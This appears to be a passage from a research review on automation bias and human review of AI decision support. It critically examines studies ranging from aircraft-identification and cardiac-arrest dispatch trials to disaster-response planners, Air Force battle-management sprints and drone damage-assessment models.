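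Control-room researchers have begun to test AI advice in the same way. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Amazu, Baldissone and colleagues (2025) evaluated an adviser they designed to reduce workload and improve situation awareness. It combines statistical models with a program that learns which recommendations to give. Related tests in a simulated control room found that the support could improve performance and reduce workload, but that situation awareness might fall as operators came to depend on it. In a simulated formaldehyde plant, 92 volunteers, in four groups with different alarms and procedures, handled three safety events. The group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedural support slightly higher than the other groups, including the one with AI, rated theirs. These ratings reflect preference and may not match how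 much the support helped.

### Identifying aircraft with advice from an AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

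Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since a little knowledge may lead people to trust AI before they understand its limits.

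The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because it includes every change of answer, even those from wrong to right. Respondents also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, about what they would get by guessing between two options, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. Those who got all five right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

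The follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looked at wrong advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the survey respondents did so in 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI.

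Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap. But they surveyed the cadets three years after the public, when AI had become much more familiar, and the academy selects its students. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, scoring 77% during practice against the public's 52%, although the model adjusted for this.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and treats this as evidence of aversion to algorithms. That figure is probably too high. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject nearly all of the correct advice. The figure more likely includes many rounds in which a person already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

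Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions. In the field, good test results that did not apply to local conditions could mislead them.

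### When the person makes the machine's answer worse

People can lose accuracy by following bad advice or by overruling good advice, and the balance between these errors determines whether a person and an automated adviser do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in units of standard deviation, using Hedges' g.

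People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When the human was the better one, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

One experiment in the collection tested people on different tasks using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement, which would mean that those who most need the AI's help are the least able to spot its mistakes.

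In more than 95% of these systems the human made the final decision, so the results apply directly to people who approve a machine's recommendations. AI has improved a great deal since 2023 and probably now outperforms people on more of these tasks. A human who lowers average accuracy may still be useful. An employer may keep an operator to prevent one catastrophic error in ten thousand decisions, and accept a few extra small errors. The experiments mostly measured average performance on ordinary cases, so we cannot tell from them how often this arrangement succeeds. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation.

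### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, an emergency dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's words, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR). *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model with dispatchers in Copenhagen, on calls about real patients. The model analysed the calls and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second.

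Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned cardiac arrests that ambulance crews had not witnessed. It detected 85.0% of these arrests, and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. Whenever the model detected a possible arrest in an eligible call, a computer randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The researchers then compared calls with shown and hidden alerts among the 654 that were confirmed arrests and met their other criteria.

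| Confirmed arrests that the model flagged | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

None of the differences in recognition or CPR was statistically significant, partly because the dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial covered only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without any help. Following every alert could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, yet Blomberg and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial to detect a difference of 10. A rough calculation from their counts puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points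 and a gain of 7, so the trial did not rule out a useful benefit.

Dispatchers with an alert on the screen still missed 22 arrests. False alarms are a likely reason. Because arrests made up only 0.7% of calls, 82% of the alerts shown to dispatchers were false, and a dispatcher who had learned this would sensibly keep questioning the caller. The alert also came only about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest anyway, which left little time to make a difference.

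Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have trained the dispatchers more. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no reasons for its alerts. If dispatchers had seen which of the caller's words triggered an alert, they could have asked about them. The trial did not vary training or explanations, so it cannot show whether either would have helped.

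If the dispatchers had treated every alert as a cardiac arrest, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests across both groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised, which would have raised the total number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. An ambulance service might well accept that increase, and could then send help automatically on every alert, leaving the dispatcher free to keep talking to the caller.

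The trial did not show what happens when the model raises no alert. The model missed 15% of arrests, and the students in Skitka's experiment would have been tempted to take the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no arrest. The Copenhagen dispatchers had less reason to do so, because technical failures stopped the model from processing a quarter of calls and the dispatchers could not tell when it was running. They might become less careful if the model were more reliable.

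### How reliance changes with experience

The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts. If the alerts taught them to notice certain phrases, they could use that knowledge when no alert appeared, and the measured benefit would shrink. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising individual decisions in this way gives biased results if people gradually become overreliant, tire of alerts or learn when to trust the tool. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

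They divide the effect of a tool after a given period into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is how much the tool changes a first-time user's performance. The habituation effect is the difference between a long-term user's performance and a first-time user's. Suppose dispatchers recognise 80 of every 100 cardiac arrests without a tool, 88 when they first get it and 83 after a year of constant use. The immediate effect is +8, the habituation effect is −5, and the total is +3. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect.

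Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. If the dispatchers in the example recognised only 76 arrests after losing the tool, the effect would be −4. A negative effect measures the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected, but the effect can also be positive if the tool has taught its users something.

To measure all of these, an experimenter would give some people the tool for the whole study, give others no access to it, and have the rest start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. This design needs more participants than a simple comparison, but it could show an employer whether to change the tool, retrain its users or schedule regular practice without it.

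Evidence suggests that experience with an automated system can increase or decrease people's reliance on it. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which early mistakes made people sceptical of a system's later advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Users may therefore catch a smaller share of a system's remaining errors as it improves.

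Better systems can still be safer overall, even if their reviewers miss a larger share of the errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer misses 30% of the errors, which leaves uncaught errors in 3% of all cases. If a better version is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer now misses 80% of the errors, the figure falls to 1.6%. The result is safer mostly because of the machine. An organisation that still counted on the reviewer to catch most errors would be mistaken, since the reviewer now catches only 20% of them.

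### Which remedies work

Skitka tested several simple remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Some received the ordinary instruction that they could check the aid. Others learned that they must check it, and a third group also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions.

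Only the training about bias helped. It reduced the number of false instructions that people obeyed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59 (43%), but not the number of events they missed when the aid failed to announce them. The order to check, the "Verify" label and the second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. The second crew member was a student who also had multiplication problems to do, so the result does not rule out a benefit from a colleague whose only job is to watch.

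Training may do so little because, as Alberdi et al. argue, "over-reliance" covers errors with different causes, and training and new procedures do not address all of them. A person who receives a false instruction can at least question it, but nothing prompts a person to remember their training when an alarm fails to sound.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that an employer can get the same results by imposing accountability.

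AI researchers have given much more attention to explanations and displays of uncertainty. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average across many designs, neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. A good explanation may still help in a particular task, and it helps most if it gives the person something to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people verify the answer independently. Romeo and Conti also found that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Copenhagen's dispatchers could have checked a highlighted phrase by asking the caller about it, but they could not have checked a score of 87% that way.

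Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice may help them judge independently, but it does not stop them from switching to wrong advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and by the model's estimate the young members of the public still switched to the AI's wrong answer in 18% of the easier rounds where it was wrong. Because no comparison group saw the advice first, the experiments cannot show whether answering first made such switches less common. It does leave a record of how often each person changed their mind and whether the change was right, which an employer could use to find out who is checking the advice.

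A forced delay before approval could also give people time to look at other evidence. How long a delay is acceptable depends on the task. In Copenhagen, even a 20-second wait would have eliminated the model's entire time advantage over the dispatchers, while a planner reading a day-old damage map could wait several minutes. The delay would help little, though, if the planner just kept looking at the same map.

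## Trials and surveys with practising operators

Laboratory experiments can show whether a person at a screen accepts bad advice. At work, that person often passes the advice on to others, who have to act on it while tired, busy or out of sight of their colleagues. Field trials can include all of these people and run at a realistic pace, and some recruit professionals who know the job. But few people take part, the organiser often has an interest in the technology, and nobody is hurt if a plan is bad. Developers still need such trials because systems built for the laboratory may never reach real use, as Ramchurn and colleagues warn in *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*.

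### A planner that gave orders to people on foot

Researchers at Nottingham and Southampton developed AtomicOrchid, a game that simulates the response to a radioactive explosion. Players with smartphones have half an hour to bring casualties, animals, fuel and uranium to safety while a virtual cloud spreads across a real campus. Each rescue takes two people with the right roles, such as a soldier and a transporter for fuel, so players constantly have to find partners. Coordinators at headquarters can see the whole cloud, but players in the field see only the radiation reading for their own position. Players who are exposed to too much radiation "die".

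The designers chose a game played on foot to include physical exertion and time pressure, which computer simulations of rescue teams usually leave out. They hired volunteers because access to real responders is limited or costly (Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues, 2015, *Human–agent collaboration for disaster response*). Most of the players were students, and researchers from Nottingham ran headquarters. The trials are therefore better evidence of how teams work under time pressure than of how experts work.

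A software planner assigned players to rescue targets, looking for the most rescues with the least walking. It used the players' positions and health, the positions of the targets and a forecast of the cloud. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016), in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*, calculate that even eight responders and 17 tasks on a 50-by-55 grid have more than 2 × 10^400 possible states, far too many to search. The planner therefore assigned the tasks first, then found each person's route, and considered only situations that could follow from the current one. It had no information about who was tired or who wanted to stay together. Players could reject a task, and the planner then looked for a plan that respected the refusal.

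*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, by Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, compares two versions of the game that used a planner. In the earlier version, headquarters was only on the loop. The planner sent instructions straight to players' phones, and coordinators could intervene only by posting text messages that everyone saw. Over two games, the planner issued 51 instructions to pairs of players. Both players accepted 24, and players explicitly rejected 11. The rest got no answer, or an answer from only one of the pair.

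How often players did as instructed depended on what the instruction would do to their team:

| What the instruction asked | Number | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| A new task for a pair that had just finished one | 23 | 91% |
| A new partner after finishing a task | 10 | 50% |
| Dropping a task already under way | 18 | 22% |

(The 18 is what remains of the 51 after the first two groups.)

Players were less likely to follow the planner's instructions when the new partner was far away, doing so only once in 17 cases. One player hesitated to leave her group after such an instruction, and when she reached her new partner two minutes later, the planner had already assigned the partner another task. Another player got two new instructions within six seconds while walking to a target with a teammate, who asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?" After a similar interruption, one pair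 agreed to ignore the planner altogether.

These players had good reasons to refuse. The planner accounted for the distance between people but not the time they would spend looking for each other and arguing about whether to split up, which Fischer and colleagues call the "social cost" of re-forming teams. But the players could not see how refusing affected others. Each refusal made the planner recalculate everyone's tasks, so a pair on the other side of the campus might lose theirs for no apparent reason.

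The coordinators at headquarters could watch everything but could intervene only through a chat channel, which players on the move rarely read. They sent 147 messages, of which 16 told players what task to do now or next, and players carried out only five of those 16. When the coordinators tried to overrule the planner, players often missed the message, ignored it or became confused about whom to obey.

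### Giving headquarters the last word

In the later version, the designers put headquarters in the loop. The planner produced a plan only when a coordinator asked for one, and the plan went to players' phones only after the coordinator approved it. The coordinator could drag different players or targets into a task, or tick "keep" to protect a task from replanning. Players who wanted to reject a task now had to ask headquarters, which could refuse. The phones now showed each task on a map, and players who tried to reject one first saw its deadline and had to confirm.

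| Two games with each version | Planner instructs players | Headquarters approves |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by both players | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Explicitly rejected | 11 | 1 |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |

Fischer and colleagues suggest from these results that a human in the loop may be preferable where unexpected problems arise. The improvement is large, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the human. Fischer and colleagues report that players rescued about the same share of targets in both versions (71.8% in the earlier, 70% in the later). On those figures, the approval step spared people many pointless instructions but did not lead to more rescues. The comparison is uncertain because Ramchurn and colleagues report 20 targets in every game, which would put the share rescued in the earlier version at about 58%.

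The planner had also improved between the versions. The earlier one made a new plan after each rejection, while the later one worked out in advance what to do if particular people refused. Ramchurn and colleagues mention pilot games in which both planners instructed players directly, without headquarters' approval. Players rejected eight plans from the earlier planner and none from the later one, and they finished more of the tasks in less time with the later one. Better software might therefore have removed most of the rejections even without headquarters' approval.

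Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the clearer phone display probably helped too, and that different people played each version. The differences in acceptance and completion were statistically significant, but the test treated each assignment as a separate observation, even though all 90 came from four games. In a game this small, one confused pair can spoil several assignments.

The recordings of headquarters are more informative than the totals. The coordinators approved 34 of the planner's 45 proposals unchanged and changed or dropped the other 11. In one case, the planner proposed a new target for two players who were already walking towards another. One of them had not pressed "accept", so the software treated both as free. The coordinator worked out what had happened, ticked "keep" and asked for a new plan, and the players carried on, unaware of the problem. The planner and the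 coordinator had the same positions on their maps, but the coordinator also knew that people often start a job before they confirm it.

Another coordinator called the planner's opening proposal "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with the ones closest to the cloud, reasoning that players should fetch the distant ones first. Two players died in the game, and only one of the three changed assignments succeeded. The planner's forecast of the cloud could have revealed the danger, but the screen gave the coordinator no warning. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the software should simulate a person's changes before anyone acts on them and point out likely problems, so that the person and the planner check each other.

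At other times the coordinators approved plans quickly and without discussion, letting through team changes they could have prevented. Fischer and colleagues call this complacency and relate it to automation bias. It appeared within half an hour, in researchers who knew they were in a trial. The remedy is not obvious, since making the coordinators examine every plan closely could overload them.

A quick approval can be a careful one if the operator has already considered the decision. In one game, a coordinator noticed a pair nearing a safe zone and told his colleague to send them to target 36 afterwards. When the planner proposed target 36 for that pair more than a minute later, the colleague approved it within two seconds, which was enough time to compare it with the choice they had already made. An auditor who looked only at approval times would have classed this as rubber-stamping. The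 auditor would also need to know whether the operator had reached a view before the advice appeared.

Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues also compared play with and without the planner. Teams completed more tasks more efficiently with the planner, and the human commanders moved into a supervisory role. Without it, players had mostly arranged their rescues face to face and paid little attention to headquarters, so there was little central control in the human-only arrangement either.

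### What emergency responders objected to

AtomicOrchid's planner became part of HAC-ER, a larger prototype that also mapped reports from the public and helped a few operators direct several drones. Its designers worked with the disaster-response charity Rescue Global, Hampshire's fire service and other British organisations. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that involving users and domain experts from the start makes systems significantly more trustworthy and usable, but is still unusual.

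In the workshops, Rescue Global's responders wanted headquarters to review incoming information before it was used to assign tasks. People who tried the drone controls cared most about being able to understand and adjust the software's plans. In separate laboratory tests, operators with these controls did better than operators who assigned the drones entirely by hand, especially when a drone dropped out and they had to replan. Some operators with the controls still relied on the software too much.

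HAC-ER also recorded the reports and decisions behind each plan. If an operator discovered a mistake, such as a "damaged building" that was really a water source, the software traced all the plans that depended on it and warned the commanders who had approved them. In tests, the warning arrived in under a minute. This addresses a weakness of ordinary approval, which is given once and stands even if the facts change, but it works only after somebody discovers the mistake.

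To evaluate the whole system, the designers held focus groups with disaster-response experts, academics and charity volunteers, who worked through a mission based on the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Most were enthusiastic about what the system could do, but they raised practical objections:

- It depended on mobile phones and a working data network. Experts wanted to be able to use voice and other channels as well, and some responders still work with paper maps, walkie-talkies and satellite phones.
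- It assumed a response lasting hours. After an earthquake the work takes days, and several organisations first have to agree on what information to share.
- Users could tell the software how far to trust each source of reports, but it was not clear how they should choose the value.
- The map of probable emergencies was on a different screen from the tools for sending out drones and people.

Some participants expected more of the software than it could do, such as recognising casualties by itself or coordinating everyone perfectly in all circumstances. Their trust was badly calibrated before they had seen the system make a mistake. Ramchurn and colleagues concluded that training has to spell out what the technology can do. They also found that responders dislike tools that take long to learn, particularly those that add to one person's work and mainly benefit someone else.

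Unlike the volunteers, who cared more about winning points, the experts put casualties before everything else and wanted to log each step on a paper map that would survive a power cut. This difference limits what the student games can show about a real emergency. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues note that soldiers and firefighters may have trained to obey orders, while medics and transport providers often have not. A fire crew might therefore have followed many of the instructions, good and bad, that the students ignored.

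Responders were attached to paper maps, so one of the tools that grew out of HAC-ER digitises the features and events they mark on them. This lets them keep their usual method and still share the information.

### Officers and software write battle plans

The US Air Force has tested planning software with working battle managers, the personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), developers spend about two weeks with battle managers, build tools for one kind of decision and test them on simulated problems. The first sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

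In the second, that July, six companies and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. The U.S. Department of War reported in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) that the software gave recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. The software was about as accurate as the people. DefenseScoop, which had a reporter at part of the event, also found that the tools helped operators decide faster and gave them a fuller picture of the battle.

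Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds, which is faster than any officer can read them. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, although the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and at 90%, 30 would be. An officer choosing from such a list has to rely on the software to rank it, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of options.

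The third sprint, in September 2025, dealt with courses of action, which are sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

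| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool only) |

The 97% figure applies to only one of several tools, and Henley gives no figures for the others. She also does not say how many plans the evaluators scored or what criteria they used. The organisers reported no "hallucinations" (outputs the software had made up), but planning software in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors.

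Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, added several cautions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but also had to handle ships, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and had to remember about 20 pages of briefing documents.

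The software received the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its algorithm. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as the information changed. The comparison was therefore between well-prepared software and badly prepared people, and the 48% is weak evidence about an experienced crew on a familiar task. But officers do face unfamiliar problems in crises, and a tool that helps most in those conditions could be very valuable.

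Those are also the conditions in which an officer is least able to check the tool. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that humans still make the final decisions, but an officer who has never worked with a jamming aircraft may not notice when the software leaves it out of a plan. Looking up the missing fact would help, unless the mistake is in the briefing documents that the officer and the software both use.

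None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's process for making an executable plan. If software did every step and got each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, about 67% of plans (0.97^13) would be free of errors. If a person caught half of the errors at each step, 82% would be. Reviewers therefore become more important as the Air Force connects the tools. In 2026 it combined software from the first three sprints in a two-week exercise, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

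Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later exercise in which officers and developers could compare runs with and without the companies' tools in real time. Participants spoke of clear benefits, but Henley gives no performance figures. Ohlund said future problems would be more ambiguous and have no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to real command, but evaluators will find it harder to agree on which plans are valid.

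### What operators say and what they do

After the third sprint, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially a sceptic, said that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and had increased her trust in it. She regarded them as a starting point to build on, as a careful user would. Captain Steven Mohan said after the second sprint that the tools improved performance "without losing operator judgment". The Air Force selected these comments for its own publicity and has not published how many recommendations the officers accepted, changed or rejected. We therefore know that some officers liked working with the tools, but not how well they checked the recommendations.

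In AtomicOrchid, what people reported or formally accepted often differed from what they did. Coordinators in the earlier version said afterwards that they had felt they were supporting the planner rather than taking control, yet five of their instructions had contradicted it. In the field, the rates at which players followed the three kinds of instruction imply that they followed about 30 of the 51, although both players had formally accepted only 24. The "accept" button would therefore have been a poor measure of trust in the planner, because some players did tasks without pressing it and players completed only 15 of the 24 tasks they had accepted.

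Wide repetition of the 97% figure could also make officers too ready to follow one of the other tools, or the same tool when it uses uncleaned data. The West Point cadets similarly deferred more to an adviser described as extensively tested.

The Air Force could test how well officers check the tools' recommendations by planting a few invalid plans among them. This would need few extra resources, because the Air Force already brings officers, software and evaluators together for two weeks at a time and scores plans as valid or invalid. It could also compare officers who first sketched their own plan with officers who did not.

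## Drones and damage-assessment models in disaster response

The planning software in AtomicOrchid and the Air Force's sprints handled simulated emergencies. In August and September 2024, emergency managers in Florida received a model's damage labels for buildings during two real disasters, Hurricanes Debby and Helene. Manzini and colleagues, whose team at Texas A&M University built the model, know of no earlier disaster in which managers used such a model on drone photographs. The researchers checked all the model's output before anyone else saw it, and in one case they withheld the results.

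### From the flight to the emergency manager

Crews from Florida State University flew the drones for a state task force, on missions that local and state agencies had ordered for their own purposes. Only one flight during Debby and two during Helene gave the researchers images the model could use. The crews also put other work ahead of sending images, so the researchers could run the model only when someone had suitable images and the time and connection to send them.

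The researchers ran the model far from the disaster area. It sorted the pixels inside each building's outline into four damage levels, from "no damage" to "destroyed", and a fifth class for buildings it could not classify. It then added up the pixels to give the building one label. Team members inspected the labels by hand and sent maps and damage counts to emergency managers. The model labelled 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene, a much stronger storm that did more damage.

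Pennsylvania's emergency agency also asked the team to process photographs from a crewed aircraft, taken after Debby's remnants had flooded Tioga County.

| Images | Date in 2024 | Size sent | Width of ground in one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida | 6 August | 14.1 GB | 4.5 cm |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania | 16 August | 456 GB | 9–11 cm |
| Mayo, Florida | 27 September | 7.0 GB | 1.7 cm |
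| Dekle Beach, Florida | 28 September | 0.015 GB | 25.3 cm |

The Dekle Beach image file is tiny because the senders reduced its resolution to send it quickly to emergency managers over a weak connection. A person can still make out a partly collapsed building, but the model had been trained on much sharper images. The researchers judged the model's labels invalid and did not pass them on. When the full-resolution images arrived, after the crews had left, the model changed its labels for 82.6% of the buildings. That percentage matches 38 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the team corrected at Dekle Beach. The total of 415 buildings therefore appears to include about 46 labels that no emergency manager received.

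The reviewers caught this failure because they knew what kind of image the model needed and could see that this one was different. An emergency manager who received only the coloured map would have had no reason to suspect a failure.

Manzini and colleagues report four practical problems: varying resolution, building outlines that did not line up with the photographs, slow connections, and map files that few people on site could read. At Dekle Beach, the team made 13 adjustments to the outlines by hand, which changed 39.1% of the labels even on the sharp images.

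The model also made many mistakes on good images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* reports that it had a macro F1 score of 0.554, on a scale from 0 to 1, in tests on disasters it had not trained on. Random labels scored 0.175. Macro F1 combines the share of labels in each class that are right with the share of buildings in that class that the model finds, and it gives all five classes equal weight. The researchers did not measure how many of the hurricane labels were right, or whether managers made better decisions because of them, so the deployments show that a model can be used in a real response but not that it improved this one.

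### Eighteen minutes of computing and a day of waiting

The model labelled 415 buildings in 18 minutes, or about 2.6 seconds each. If a person needed 30 seconds per building, the same job would take about three and a half hours. The model saved perhaps three hours of labelling, but each set of images took about a day to arrive. Halving the transfer time would have saved half a day on every set, compared with nine minutes in total from doubling the model's speed.

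The delay in processing Pennsylvania's images had little to do with AI. One flight along the Tioga River produced 436 large images, which the agency shared through an online storage service. The researchers had to download all 456 GB through a web browser and then move the files to the computer that ran the model, steps that would have taken just as long with a better damage model. Downloading that much in a day requires a sustained connection of 42 megabits per second.

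In Florida, the crews relied on limited satellite and mobile connections. After one Helene flight, someone carried the image to emergency managers by hand, and the model could not process it until the field teams had gone home. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments* notes that decision-makers usually don't look at drone images until at least a day after the flight, partly because they need to sleep. Checking and realigning the outlines also takes time, but the researchers did not record how much.

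Automatic labelling becomes more valuable as the disaster grows. Under the same assumptions, labelling 20,000 buildings would take about 167 hours of human work or 14 to 15 hours of computing. Drone teams at recent disasters have delivered between 47 and 369 GB of images a day, more than the available experts could look through. The researchers therefore want to run the model beside the drone crew and send only the labels, which could speed up decisions by a day.

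Emergency managers seem to care more about this delay than about accuracy. Of the 91 practitioners who attended formal training on the system, only one asked about the model's evaluation. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports that practitioners in Florida exercises were open to 50% accuracy if the information arrived within a day. That is reasonable for deciding where to look first, since a crew that finds an intact house has made only a short unnecessary trip, but it is much riskier for deciding which areas don't need to be checked.

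### Roads labelled "clear"

The same team also tried a road model during the two hurricanes. It classified stretches of road as clear, partly affected or wholly affected, and covered about three square miles in five minutes. Practitioners largely ignored its "clear" labels but inspected reported damage at once to see whether it would stop their vehicles. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* concludes from conversations with them that false positives were far more tolerable than false negatives.

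Test results for the design used in Florida suggest that false negatives were common. Its F1 score was 0.912 for clear roads, 0.263 for wholly affected roads and 0.005 for partly affected ones. It almost never recognised partial damage, such as debris over half a lane. The model must have labelled some damaged roads "clear", and practitioners were not checking roads with that label.

A developer can reduce these misses by lowering the threshold, the probability of damage above which the model flags a road. Suppose that a needless inspection costs ten minutes and that an ambulance loses ninety minutes if it meets an unreported blockage. If the probability of damage is p, flagging the road wastes (1 − p) × 10 minutes on average, and leaving it unflagged loses p × 90. The two are equal at 10%:

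threshold = cost of a needless check / (cost of a needless check + cost of a missed blockage) = 10 / (10 + 90)

The model should then flag any road with more than a 10% chance of damage, even though most roads near that threshold will be clear. If crews checked half of the "clear" roads before anyone relied on them, the average loss from a missed blockage would fall to 45 minutes and the threshold would rise to 10/55, or about 18%. The right threshold therefore depends on what people do with the labels, and a developer who wrongly assumes that crews will check the "clear" roads will set it too high.

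A lower threshold works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right, and they may not be if the database draws the road in the wrong place. In the team's collection of images from ten disasters, about 9% of the mapped road length lay off the actual road, so the model would have been classifying grass or trees. Every extra flag also takes crew time, and the formula does not account for a shortage of it. An emergency centre could instead keep a moderate threshold and send someone to check the "clear" roads that matter most, such as the route to the hospital.

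### The 2026 exercise

The developers now call the building and road models CLARKE. In May 2026, Florida State University included the system in a large exercise for drone teams in Florida and Missouri. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine of the flights. The two models together took an average of 3.5 minutes per flight, while uploading the images took about an hour, even with working phone networks, which a real disaster area might not have.

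The road model flagged 35.3% of roughly 50 km of road as damaged (about 18 km), when only about 5% (2.5 km) had any damage. Shadows, dark tar and misplaced road lines all caused false flags. Even if the model found every damaged stretch, at most 14% of the flagged length could have been right. Most of the flagged road was undamaged for the same reason that most alarms about rare faults are false. Crews who inspected such flags at once would spend most of their time on good roads and would probably soon ignore the flags. The researchers concluded that the road model was not ready for operational use.

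The researchers call the building model mature, but the exercise is weak evidence for this. The model labelled about 83% of 320 buildings correctly, but labelling every building "no damage" would have been right about 90% of the time, because only 31 had any damage. The researchers consider exercises poor tests of a model's accuracy because there is so little damage to find. It is more encouraging that the model did not obviously fail in Missouri, since the earlier model had done badly in the unfamiliar landscape of Pennsylvania.

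In the exercise, a data manager also checked the model's results before releasing them to the emergency managers. The researchers insist that this person must be skilled in machine learning and do more than glance at the output. The drone crews, the data manager and the emergency managers usually have no direct contact, so an emergency manager who doubts a label cannot easily ask about it. The researchers warn that releasing unchecked results could make developers legally liable.

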